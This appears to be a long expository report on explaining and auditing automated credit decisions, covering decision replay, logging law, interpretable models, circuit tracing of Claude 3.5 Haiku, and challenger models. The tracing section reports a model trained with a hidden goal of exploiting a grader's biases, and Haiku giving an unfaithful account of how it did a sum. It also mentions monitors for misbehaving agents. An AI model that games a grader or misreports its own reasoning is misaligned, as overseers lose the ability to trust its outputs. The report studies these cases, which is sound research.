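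Han had kept the old model, so the reasons for the denial could be tested. Three separate changes, each to one input, brought the score below 0.55 and turned the denial into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons. These results support the reasons less than they seem to, because the score was only 0.008 above the threshold and a small improvement in almost any input the model used might have had the same effect. In a borderline case, comparing how far each input moves the score is more informative than checking whether the decision flips.

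The refresh changed the decision for 23 of the 1,937 applicants Han had set aside for testing, or about 1.2%. The two models had almost identical overall accuracy, so a routine performance comparison would not have revealed these changes. All 23 applicants had old scores within about 0.016 of a threshold. A small error in the data could have mattered most for these applicants, and a lender that discards its old models can no longer check their cases.

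### Running the model before accepting a reason

An examiner usually replays a decision after the company has given its reasons. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, FAX, that makes the replay part of writing the explanation. FAX is for systems in which a language model explains the decisions of another model, called the target.

The language model first drafts an explanation using tools such as SHAP, then splits the draft into separate claims. SHAP and the language model's general knowledge can suggest a claim but cannot confirm it. If a claim lacks direct evidence from the target, the system plans up to three tests, in which it edits the inputs and runs the target again. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits unresolved claims or marks them as uncertain.

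Kim and colleagues tested FAX on three models that play Crafter, a computer game about gathering resources and surviving. They had trained each model to prefer something different, such as finding diamonds or avoiding fights, so general knowledge of the game was not enough to explain a move. To grade an explanation, they had a language model use it to make five predictions about what the game-playing model would do in altered situations. They then ran the game-playing model in those situations and counted the correct predictions.

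| Method | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| FAX | 0.46 |
| Dashboard of raw tool outputs | 0.20 |
| Language model that reflects on its draft and rewrites it | 0.18 |
| Same drafting process without tests | 0.17 |

FAX did much better than the version that only reflected on its draft, so the improvement came from testing claims, not from rewriting. The untested explanations were just as fluent. More than half of the predictions from FAX explanations were still wrong. The score also can't be read as the share of true statements in an explanation, because each explanation leads to its own set of predictions, and one that describes a few simple behaviours may get easier ones. Nobody has yet tested whether people predict the target better after reading a FAX explanation.

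FAX had no clear advantage on three familiar datasets, which covered credit, diabetes and reoffending. It scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.5, but a language model with no explanation tools scored 0.74. That model could often use general knowledge to infer which inputs drive such predictions. The researchers then retrained each target model without its most important input. On the reoffending data, the score without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.54, while FAX's average over the three datasets stayed about the same, at 0.71. A bank that tests its explanations on a conventional credit model may therefore get good results from a system that relies only on general knowledge of lending.

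With verification, FAX used about 38,700 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) per question, compared with 14,900 without it. Kim and colleagues consider the extra processing acceptable where faithfulness matters, which would surely include refusal letters. They also warn that a "verified" explanation is not guaranteed to be correct in general, and that people may trust it too much.

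FAX can also reject a reason that is correct in one sense, because it treats a claim as refuted if removing the supposedly critical factor leaves the decision unchanged. For the applicant whose bankruptcy and very low income were each enough for a refusal, FAX would drop both reasons from the explanation.

### Checks that use only the record

Some checks don't require running the model. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, studied one for automated job interviews. A language model judged synthetic interview answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. It rated each answer on three criteria and quoted the words that supported each judgement. A simple program then checked whether the quoted words appeared in the answer.

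In the final test, the language model made 648 judgements about 216 answers. The program flagged six and passed 608, and the other 34 needed no quotation. Before the check, nine of the system's 200 definite recommendations disagreed with the reference judgements. With the check and its accompanying decision rules, eight of 195 disagreed. In an earlier round with another 216 answers, the number of disagreements stayed at 26. The reference judgements came mostly from AI-assisted annotation, so a disagreement is not necessarily an error.

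The check had little effect because the quotations were nearly always genuine. If a candidate says, "I asked my manager to call the customer back," a model might quote this as evidence of taking responsibility. The quotation would be accurate but wouldn't support the conclusion. The car loan letter has a similar weakness. Anyone can trace "delinquent credit obligations" to two late payments in the applicant's file, but this doesn't show that the late payments led to the refusal.

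Alsayed also tested whether recommendations stayed the same when a candidate gave the same answer in different words. This resembles a replay in which the examiner changes something that should not matter. If three versions of an answer with the same meaning did not all get the same definite recommendation, the system withheld its recommendation on all three. In the final test, the system withheld 11 more recommendations under this rule, ten of which had agreed with the reference judgements. Unstable recommendations are a reason to look more closely at a system, but in this test instability was a poor guide to which recommendations were wrong.

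A fuller record makes more checks possible. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) compared two kinds of record for software that decides which computing jobs may run under a company's policies. An ordinary log recorded one proposal, whether the software accepted it, and the reasons for any rejection. A decision record also listed the alternatives, the reasons any were rejected, and the ranking of the rest. Chernov then tested how many of six audit questions could be answered from each kind of record, such as what else the system had considered and whether an auditor could re-derive the choice. The average was 6.0 for the decision record and 2.0 for the ordinary log.

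The comparison favours the new record, because Chernov chose the questions and several of them concern alternatives, which the ordinary system never considers. Chernov also re-derived all ten decisions in the test from the record alone, by picking the highest-ranked option that had passed the policies. The test was small, and it did not recalculate the rankings, so it would have missed a wrong one. Similarly, confirming that 17% is above the bank's 12% threshold does not check that the model returns 17%. The prototype also left out the circumstances of each decision, such as the region or the cost limit, which an auditor might need for a full replay.

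### What breaks a replay

The most obvious obstacle is an updated model. A bank can keep its own credit model, but often not a language model that runs on another company's servers. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, over 185 days. The first two releases usually reached the same verdict on every case. Agreement with the first release then fell to 91%, and each changed verdict was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases changed verdicts on different cases, so the overall agreement rate did not show which old decisions needed to be reviewed.

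A provider can also withdraw settings that a replay needs, such as temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Han found that Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set the temperature to zero, and that Anthropic's service never let users choose a random seed.

Without such controls, outputs can vary from one run to the next. With the temperature at zero, a small model on Han's own computer gave the same verdict in all 320 runs. When Han set neither temperature nor seed, an average of only 83% of the runs on each case gave the most common verdict. Claude Opus 5 deviated in just one of 960 runs. In that run it changed a clear credit approval to a referral and gave a plausible reason, a single missed payment. A customer who received that answer would have had no reason to suspect it was due to chance.

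Setting the temperature to zero does not always make a model produce the same text each time it is given the same prompt. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who ran one prompt 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The texts differed because the server's arithmetic depended slightly on how many requests it was processing together. After the researchers corrected for this, all 1,000 texts were the same, but a new chip or software version could still change the result.

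If exact replay is impossible, the examiner can run the unchanged case many times to measure the natural variation. Mahale proposes not reporting any effect smaller than this variation. If the score for the car loan varied between 14% and 20% on unchanged runs, a single drop to 15% after correcting the late payments would not show that the correction had an effect, but a drop to 9% would be evidence that it did.

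The bank also has to store the data it receives from outside suppliers, because that data can change. If the log records only that the bank requested a credit report, repeating the request will return today's report, which may no longer show the late payments. The bank may need the supplier's permission to store the original report.

A successful replay does not show that a system followed the same steps each time or made good decisions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes an agent that examined a faulty record containing a negative trade price. The agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but escalated the case to a human in only one, a difference that a log of final decisions alone would have hidden. Han found that a small language model, with its temperature set to zero, gave the same decisions each time it assessed 32 real credit applications, but it approved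 every applicant, including 12 whom the older credit model had denied.

### Decisions spread over several organisations

One company rarely holds everything needed for a replay. Piernot notes that the company using a system, its software supplier, the cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of the evidence. The company that owes the customer an explanation may therefore be unable to produce one.

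Information can also be lost between steps. Han gives the example of a lending system in which one agent collects and summarises an applicant's file, another assesses the risk, and a third decides. If a summary leaves out an important detail about income and nobody has stored the full file, the final agent's reasons may accurately describe the summary it received, but nobody can discover that the decision was based on incomplete information.

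Many American mortgage lenders already depend on shared systems. Han analysed 24.4 million applications to 4,487 lenders in six large states between 2019 and 2023. Each year, two systems, both owned by government-sponsored mortgage companies, handled between 78% and 90% of the automated assessments. The data do not include whether the owners keep old versions. If they don't, a single update could prevent many lenders from replaying their past decisions.

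### Record-keeping rules

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants, to log events automatically. Companies will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities will be able to demand access. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

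The amendment did not postpone the right to an explanation. Since 2 August 2026, people affected by certain high-risk decisions have been able to ask the company that made the decision to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover how the system produced its output. Mahale points out that for about sixteen months the Act gives people this right without requiring anyone to keep the logs that could support an answer.

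Once the logging duties begin, they may still not guarantee that a decision can be replayed. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For credit scoring and recruitment, it leaves the level of detail to the provider. European standards bodies have drafted a logging standard that may fill this gap, but the draft is not public. Logs may also be deleted too soon. Providers must keep the general technical description of a system for ten years, but a rejected job applicant who complains after seven months may find that the log of the decision has gone. Banks instead follow existing financial record-keeping rules, which legislators did not design to trace what caused a model's output.

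Voluntary guidance for AI agents is more demanding. After an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, experts from companies, governments and universities set out ten principles for managing agents. One is auditability, meaning authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a task and afterwards. Developers should log the agent's inputs, its use of other software, its outputs and its reasoning, including the plans it rejected. If several agents work together, whoever coordinates them should keep the records consistent across organisations.

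Companies that use agents should also protect their logs against tampering, for example with cryptographic proof. This prevents anyone from changing the agent's recorded reasoning without being detected, but the reasoning can still be unfaithful, because the language model that wrote it may have left out what drove the decision.

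## Following the computation inside the model

An examiner who replays a decision with altered inputs can see how the output changes, but not how the model computes it. With some models, the examiner can follow the calculation itself. This takes seconds for a small decision tree. For a large language model, it can take hours to understand part of the processing behind one short sentence.

### Two models that a person can read

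Suppose the bank had scored the car loan with a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of questions. This one has only two questions, and each pair of answers leads to a fixed estimate of risk:

| Late payments in the past two years? | Car more than ten years old? | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 17% |
| Yes | No | 9% |
| No | Yes | 15% |
| No | No | 7% |

The applicant has late payments and a fourteen-year-old car, so her path leads to 17%, which is above the bank's threshold of 12%. The path is a faithful built-in explanation because nothing else affected the score. If the bank's letter cited "length of residence", anyone with the tree could see that the letter was wrong.

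The path doesn't show which answer mattered, though. Without the late payments, she would have ended up at 15%, and the bank would still have refused her. To find out what the refusal depended on, the examiner also has to follow the paths the applicant didn't take. That is easy with four paths and much harder with several hundred.

An additive model avoids this difficulty by giving each input its own contribution, which doesn't depend on the other inputs:

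score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here b is a starting value, and each f is a curve that turns one input into a number of points. The bank can plot every curve. For our applicant, the model might start at 5% and add 1 point for her income, 1 for her debts, 1.5 for the late payments, 0.5 for the recent move and 8 for the car, which makes 17%. If a clean payment record, a long residence and a newer car each add nothing, correcting the first two lowers the score to 15%, while changing only the car lowers it to 9%.

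No two inputs in this model have a joint effect that would need to be divided between them. The car adds 8 points whatever her payment record, and the order in which an examiner corrects the inputs makes no difference. Many credit models add up log-odds instead of percentage points. Their contributions are also separate, but the same contribution changes the percentage by different amounts for different applicants.

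### The case for using only readable models

Cynthia Rudin's answer to unreliable post-hoc explanations is to use models like these from the start. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) summarises her 2019 argument that it is too risky to base an important decision on a model that its developers did not design to be explained, because nobody can guarantee that an explanation of it is faithful. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate.

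Readable models can also expose faults that nobody thought to look for. Madsen and colleagues cite an investigation of automated hiring that found that a hospital that needed people to enter patient data accepted only candidates with computer programming experience. Fairness statistics would probably have missed this, because they measure only attributes chosen in advance, such as sex or age. The programming requirement would have been visible in a decision tree as one of the questions.

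The practical objection to Rudin's advice is that most companies can't follow it. According to Madsen and colleagues, lenders and insurers mainly use post-hoc explanations because they lack the staff to develop specialised readable models. They can choose between basic readable models, such as decision trees, which are often less accurate, and ready-made neural networks, which they can't read. Rudin's supporters answer that convenience should not decide the matter, and that legal duties to explain decisions may eventually force companies to change.

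This reply is stronger for some tasks than for others. A decision tree can use a loan application, which is mostly a list of numbers, but it cannot do much with a scanned letter or a recorded interview. A lender that says a readable model would be too inaccurate can train one on its own records and publish the difference in accuracy.

Madsen and colleagues' second objection is harder to answer. Many models that researchers have presented as readable are only partly readable.

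### Why a built-in explanation can mislead

Attention weights are the best-known case. Madsen and colleagues explain that the weights correctly describe how much each intermediate result counts towards the output, but that people read them as the importance of each word. In the older networks the paper discusses, another part of the model has already mixed information from different words, so a large weight at the position of the word "bankruptcy" may reflect something the model picked up from an earlier sentence.

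Modular networks have a similar weakness. They answer a question by assembling a short program, such as one that finds all the numbers in a text, filters them and picks the largest. A person can read the program, but each step is itself a neural network, so there is little guarantee that the step called "filter" filters the numbers.

The same problem can occur in a plain additive model if its inputs are hard to interpret. Suppose the largest contribution to a refusal comes from an "account stability score" of 0.31, which a supplier's neural network calculated from two years of bank transactions. The bank can report this contribution exactly, but neither the bank nor the applicant can tell whether the score was low because she missed rent payments or because she had recently changed banks.

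Some developers try to solve this by choosing inputs that people understand. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network estimates a few concepts that people have named, and a simple model calculates the output from those estimates alone. The concepts serve as the explanation. This explanation can be wrong if the estimates also carry information unrelated to the concepts, a problem called concept leakage.

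An invented example shows how this can happen. A lender's model estimates one concept, "financial strain", on a scale from 0 to 1, and a small decision tree turns the estimate into a risk of default. The training data include 1,000 past borrowers whom the lender's staff had labelled as strained:

| Strained borrowers | Number | Defaults | Default rate | Estimate of strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With old cars | 500 | 75 | 15% | 0.95 |
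| With newer cars | 500 | 25 | 5% | 0.90 |

If the estimate meant only "strained" or "not strained", the tree would have to give all 1,000 borrowers the same risk of 10%. The network can improve the final predictions by producing slightly higher estimates for borrowers with old cars. The tree then splits the group at 0.92 and assigns risks of 15% and 5%. Estimates on both sides of the split are close enough to 1 to count as correct, so measuring the network's accuracy on the concept would not reveal the problem.

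With a threshold of 12%, the lender refuses financially strained applicants with old cars and tells them the reason was financial strain, but it lends to equally strained applicants with newer cars. Camburu and colleagues had to rule out a similar "handshake" in their beer reviews, where the choice of words could carry a hidden signal.

An examiner can look for leakage by rounding every estimate to 0 or 1, retraining the tree and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Lost accuracy is only a warning sign, because a graded estimate may reflect real degrees of strain. A more direct test is to replay one application with only the car changed. If the estimate of strain drops from 0.95 to 0.90 and the refusal becomes an approval, the letter should have mentioned the car.

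### Replacing the last step of a network

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, acknowledge that only part of their model is readable. They train a neural network as usual, then replace its final step with a simple, transparent classifier that turns the network's internal description of a case into a prediction. This classifier might be a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar training cases and takes a majority vote.

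Suppose a bank used the five past borrowers nearest to an applicant, of whom three defaulted and two repaid. The wrapper predicts default, and the five records fully account for the vote. The applicant can also dispute a specific record. If one of the three defaults was a clerical error, correcting it would leave two defaults against three repayments and reverse the prediction. Su and colleagues tested a related use, finding which training examples someone would have to remove to change a decision, and did better than an earlier method.

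They compared wrappers with the original networks on two tasks, detecting toxic language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Depending on the dataset, between 12% and 27% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in performance, and some of these favoured the wrapper. Replacing the last step therefore often led to little or no loss of accuracy.

As with Han's two credit models, similar accuracy does not mean identical decisions. If a network and its wrapper are each right about 90% of applicants, they could still disagree about as many as 20%. Su and colleagues say they do not try to approximate the original network, unlike the developers of mimic models, who train a second model to copy the first one's outputs. The explanations are faithful to the wrapper because it used those examples to make its prediction. The vote was not part of the original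 network's computation, so a bank that still decides with the network can't give the wrapper's reasons in its letters.

Even a bank that decides with the wrapper can explain only the vote, because the network still determines which past borrowers count as similar, and nobody can read how. The bank may also have to shorten the explanation, which can make it misleading. If the two nearest borrowers are the two who repaid, showing only those would contradict the refusal. A bank can also hardly send one customer the credit records of five others. Su and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of this kind are impossible if the training data are private.

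### How to trace a language model

For systems that read free text, researchers have tried to make the original network readable. Anthropic published a method for this in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Newer models are far more capable, but these two papers are still the most detailed published accounts of how such tracing works and where it fails.

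A language model passes each token of text through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and layers called MLPs process the information at each token using artificial neurons. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a person can learn very little from a list of active neurons.

The researchers therefore start by looking for more meaningful units, called features. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the MLP layers do while using as few features as possible at any moment. Training minimises the following quantity:

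Loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

Here y is the real output of a layer and ŷ is its reconstruction from features. A larger λ leads to fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active at each token. To label a feature, a person looks at the texts that activate it most. A feature that activates on mentions of Austin, Houston and the Alamo might get the label "Texas".

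Next, the researchers replace the MLP layers with the features to build a replacement model. On an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases. This comparison left out tokens that were easy for the original to predict or that it predicted wrongly. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the test model and 21.7% for Haiku. Small errors in early layers can grow in later ones.

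Half is too low for explaining individual outputs, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They add the missing part of each layer's output back as an "error node" and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The corrected version then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but the corrections force this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

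The researchers can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others and the output. The strength of each connection is

A = a × w

where a is the activity of the first feature and w is the weight of its connection to the second. If "Texas" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 towards "say Austin", it contributes 1. A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the weak ones. They can typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

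For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model. To test whether it also describes the original, the researchers change the activity of chosen features while the original runs. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

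A medical example is closer to the decisions that companies have to explain. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy not named in the prompt. When they suppressed these features, Haiku suggested asking about loss of appetite, a sign of its second hypothesis, gallbladder and bile duct problems. In another case, Haiku suggested asking a breathless man about chest pain, but the graph did not show whether it had weighed the possible diagnoses against each other.

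### A stated method that differs from the traced one

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95, and the graph contained two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" into "a sum near 92". The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" gave 95.

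When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition from text written by people, and learned to do addition separately. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary program, which imitated human explanations, had the same fault.

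Replaying the sum with other numbers would not have exposed the difference, because both methods give the same answer to any sum they handle correctly, including 95 for this one. Interventions gave better evidence. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, which fits separate paths producing them. The last digit would also be 8 if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly showed the separate paths but did not predict every detail.

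### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of work. A loan application with supporting documents could run to thousands of words.

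Error nodes account for part of the gap. They influence the output, but nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 61% of the influence on the output led back through features to the prompt's words, and the rest started at error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes open software for the same kind of tracing, reports about 80% for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The gap matters most for unusual inputs. Haiku refused a scrambled request for malicious software, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes.

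The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model moved information from one place to another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku chose option B because a feature had marked B as the correct answer, but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct. A lender that asks a language model to choose between "approve", "refer" and "refuse" could likewise learn that a feature had marked "refuse" as the correct answer without learning why.

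Labels are another source of error. Addition features are unusually easy to check because researchers can try every pair of two-digit numbers and see exactly when a feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that several labels they had based only on examples of text were wrong. For example, they had labelled the feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5". Features with labels such as "financial strain" would be harder to check, and a wrong label would mislead a reader in much the same way as concept leakage.

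### What an intervention proves

If suppressing a group of features changes the output, those features can affect the output for that prompt. This is better evidence than the graph alone, but it does not show that the features were the main cause or that the researchers have found every path.

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example in a version of Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The model had learned to write answers that would score well with an automated grader with known biases, including one in favor of chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "chocolate". Suppressing the features for the grader's biases changed the answer to "vegetables", so an explanation that attributed the answer to the hidden goal would have passed the test. But the path through those features was weak. Stronger paths ran directly from ordinary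 cooking features to "chocolate", apparently because training had also given the model a habit of mentioning it.

A weak path can have this effect when two answers are close. Suppose the habit gives "chocolate" 9 points, the hidden goal adds 2, and "vegetables" has 10. Chocolate wins 11 to 10, but without the hidden goal it would lose 10 to 9, even though the habit supplied most of its score.

Other tests keep the proposed path and disable the rest of the model to check whether the path can produce the output alone. An incomplete path can also pass these tests if the model has more than one path that can produce the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a warning by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that a small set of components can account for the whole effect and still omit other components that contributed to it.

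This could have serious consequences in lending. A model might have one path from late payments to "refuse" and another from the applicant's postcode to "refuse", either of which can push the refusal score to its maximum of 10. An examiner who has found only the first path disables everything else, still gets 10, and reports that late payments fully account for the refusal. The report omits the postcode, which may stand in for race. If the examiner instead disables the late-payment path, the score stays at 10, which would reveal that something else also drives the refusal. Running both tests is therefore much safer than running either alone.

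How researchers intervene can also affect the result. In many of their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of features, which is a stronger change than switching them off. They usually altered several features at once, and picked the range of layers that produced the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues note that some of the resulting changes inside the model are bound to agree with the graph because of how the intervention works, so they put most weight on changes in the model's answers.

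A broader test by Ameisen and colleagues gave mixed results. They switched off individual features and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph had ranked all the effects correctly. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers.

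Later research gives more reasons for caution. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues, who found that an intervention can change the output by activating a pathway the model was not using before. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* adds that a good average score can hide failures on individual inputs, which is a problem for anyone who has to explain why one person was refused. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested automated searches for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task. The usual faithfulness score sometimes ranked a worse circuit above a better one that the search had already found.

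### From full explanations to monitoring

Two of the leading research teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that their team at Google DeepMind has given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now focuses on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning and on finding the causes of particular incidents. This work may be more useful to lenders than a complete map of a model, because someone checking a refusal letter, like someone investigating an incident, needs to know which circumstances drove one decision.

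Banks have shown interest mainly in monitoring. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, 2024) proposed using internal tracing to monitor compliance with financial rules. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried related methods at Barclays on trading strategies, sentiment analysis, and the detection of bias and false statements, but noted that the industry had not yet widely adopted them. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the bank had built a research system that inspects the internal activity of AI agents and flags when one is about to do something risky. A monitor like this can be useful if its warnings are reliable, even if it doesn't identify the reasons for a decision, which a refusal letter has to do.

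A bank also needs access to a model's internal workings to trace its computation, and it usually has none if the model runs on another company's servers. It can get this access by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes all the learned numbers. Anthropic released tracing tools for several such models in May 2025. CLT-Forge reports training a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight high-end chips, so a bank could afford to try this with a model of that size.

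## Challenger models and what each kind can test

An examiner who cannot see inside a bank's credit model can still compare it with a challenger. Banks often call the deployed model the champion and mostly use challengers to decide whether to replace it.

*PDx* (2025) describes such a contest for digital lending. Each month, the developers train challengers on the newest data and test them against the champion on recent loans from outside the training period. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit-scoring system for small Malaysian businesses in which challengers run in parallel with the champion. If a challenger consistently does better, the system notifies bank officers, who review the results before switching models.

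These contests compare how well the models perform. If a challenger predicts defaults better than the champion, the bank has a reason to switch, but it hasn't learned whether last week's refusal letters gave the right reasons.

A second model can also become part of the decision. The Malaysian system runs an older scorecard alongside the new model and uses the worse of the two risk ratings. If the scorecard gave the worse rating, a bank that explained only the new model would give the business the wrong reasons.

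### What bank supervisors expect

The practice of comparing models comes from model validation, in which a bank checks that its models work as intended. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The guidance defines benchmarking as comparing a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from other data or models (OCC, 2011). For a credit model, the benchmark might be an outside vendor's model or credit bureau data.

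Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should investigate when the model and the benchmark disagree. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the deployed model is wrong, because the benchmark is also a prediction. Agreement is evidence for the model, but the bank should avoid "a false degree of comfort". A bank that buys a model without seeing its code may have to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which works like a replay with altered inputs.

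SR 11-7 also made "effective challenge" a guiding principle. The Federal Reserve's covering letter describes this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. A challenger model gives these people evidence, but they still have to interpret any disagreement between the models and have enough authority to act on it.

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The old guidance discussed benchmarking mainly as a way to monitor models in use. The new guidance lists benchmarking and interpretability measures as ways to judge whether a model's design is sound when studying its theory is less practical. This suits machine-learning models, which often have little theory to study. However, its validation section leaves out the old definition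 of benchmarking and the advice on how to interpret agreement and disagreement.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor control of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. Inaccurate refusal letters therefore remain a legal problem under Regulation B, whether or not the bank has run a challenger model. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

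The guidance also excludes generative AI (including language models) and AI agents, so it doesn't explain how a bank should benchmark a language model that judges loan applications. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the regulators planned to request information about banks' use of both technologies.

British rules make no such exception. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) call for independent validation of every model that informs business decisions, whatever technology it uses. The principles have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

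Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests insurers have the option of using complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also propose that developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than challengers when the inputs vary substantially. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a bank must not consider a bought-in model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model, so benchmarking alone would not be enough.

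### Three kinds of challenger

For the car loan, an examiner could train a challenger on the scores the deployed model gave past applicants. This challenger is a mimic model, a transparent model that learns to reproduce the deployed model's outputs. If it works well, it will also return about 17% for the refused applicant. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the deployed model's over many applicants.

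The examiner could instead train a challenger on whether past borrowers repaid. This is an outcome model, and it is trained without the bank's scores. It might put the applicant's risk at 10% or 20%, depending on what happened to similar borrowers.

Some companies reverse the usual roles. They make decisions with a model that people can read, and use an opaque one to check it.

| Challenger | What it learns from | What it can help answer | What it cannot answer |
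|---|---|---|---|
| Mimic model | The deployed model's scores | Which inputs go with a high score? | Are the scores right? |
| Outcome model | Whether borrowers repaid | Which inputs go with default? | What did the deployed model rely on? |
| Opaque challenger | The same data as a transparent deployed model | Is the transparent model missing a useful pattern? | Why did the deployed model refuse this applicant? |

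The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found that companies in banking and insurance use opaque challengers as benchmarks and to choose or combine inputs for the transparent model (*Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*). For example, an opaque challenger might predict better because it has learned that old cars matter mainly when the loan is long. The bank could then add "old car and long loan" to its scorecard as a single input. The ICO would expect the bank to document where this input came from and justify what it represents.

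The deployed model's reasons are readable in this arrangement, so the challenger tests its accuracy. But the challenger can affect the reasons for a decision if staff see its results. Suppose the scorecard gives an applicant a risk of 11%, the challenger gives 19%, and a loan officer who sees both refuses the loan. The scorecard can't explain this refusal, because 11% is below the threshold. The ICO says if a challenger's results feed into decisions, companies should hold it to the same standards of explanation as a deployed model.

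Mimic models are the most useful kind for checking explanations. An examiner can train one from the inputs and outputs in a decision log, even if the bank has deleted the deployed model. But a log doesn't cover every combination of inputs. If nearly everyone with an old car also had late payments, the mimic may attribute the car's effect to the late payments. An examiner who can still run the deployed model can fill this gap by using it to score invented applicants with old cars and perfect payment records.

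### How Distill-and-Compare works

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) compared a mimic model with an outcome model. Newer methods can build much closer mimics, but the comparison shows clearly what each kind of challenger contributes.

The method is for auditors who cannot run the deployed model but have a set of past cases with the inputs, score and real-world outcome for each. The developer may have trained the model on different cases, and some inputs may be missing. Journalists at ProPublica were in this position when they used a public records request to a Florida county to obtain data on COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

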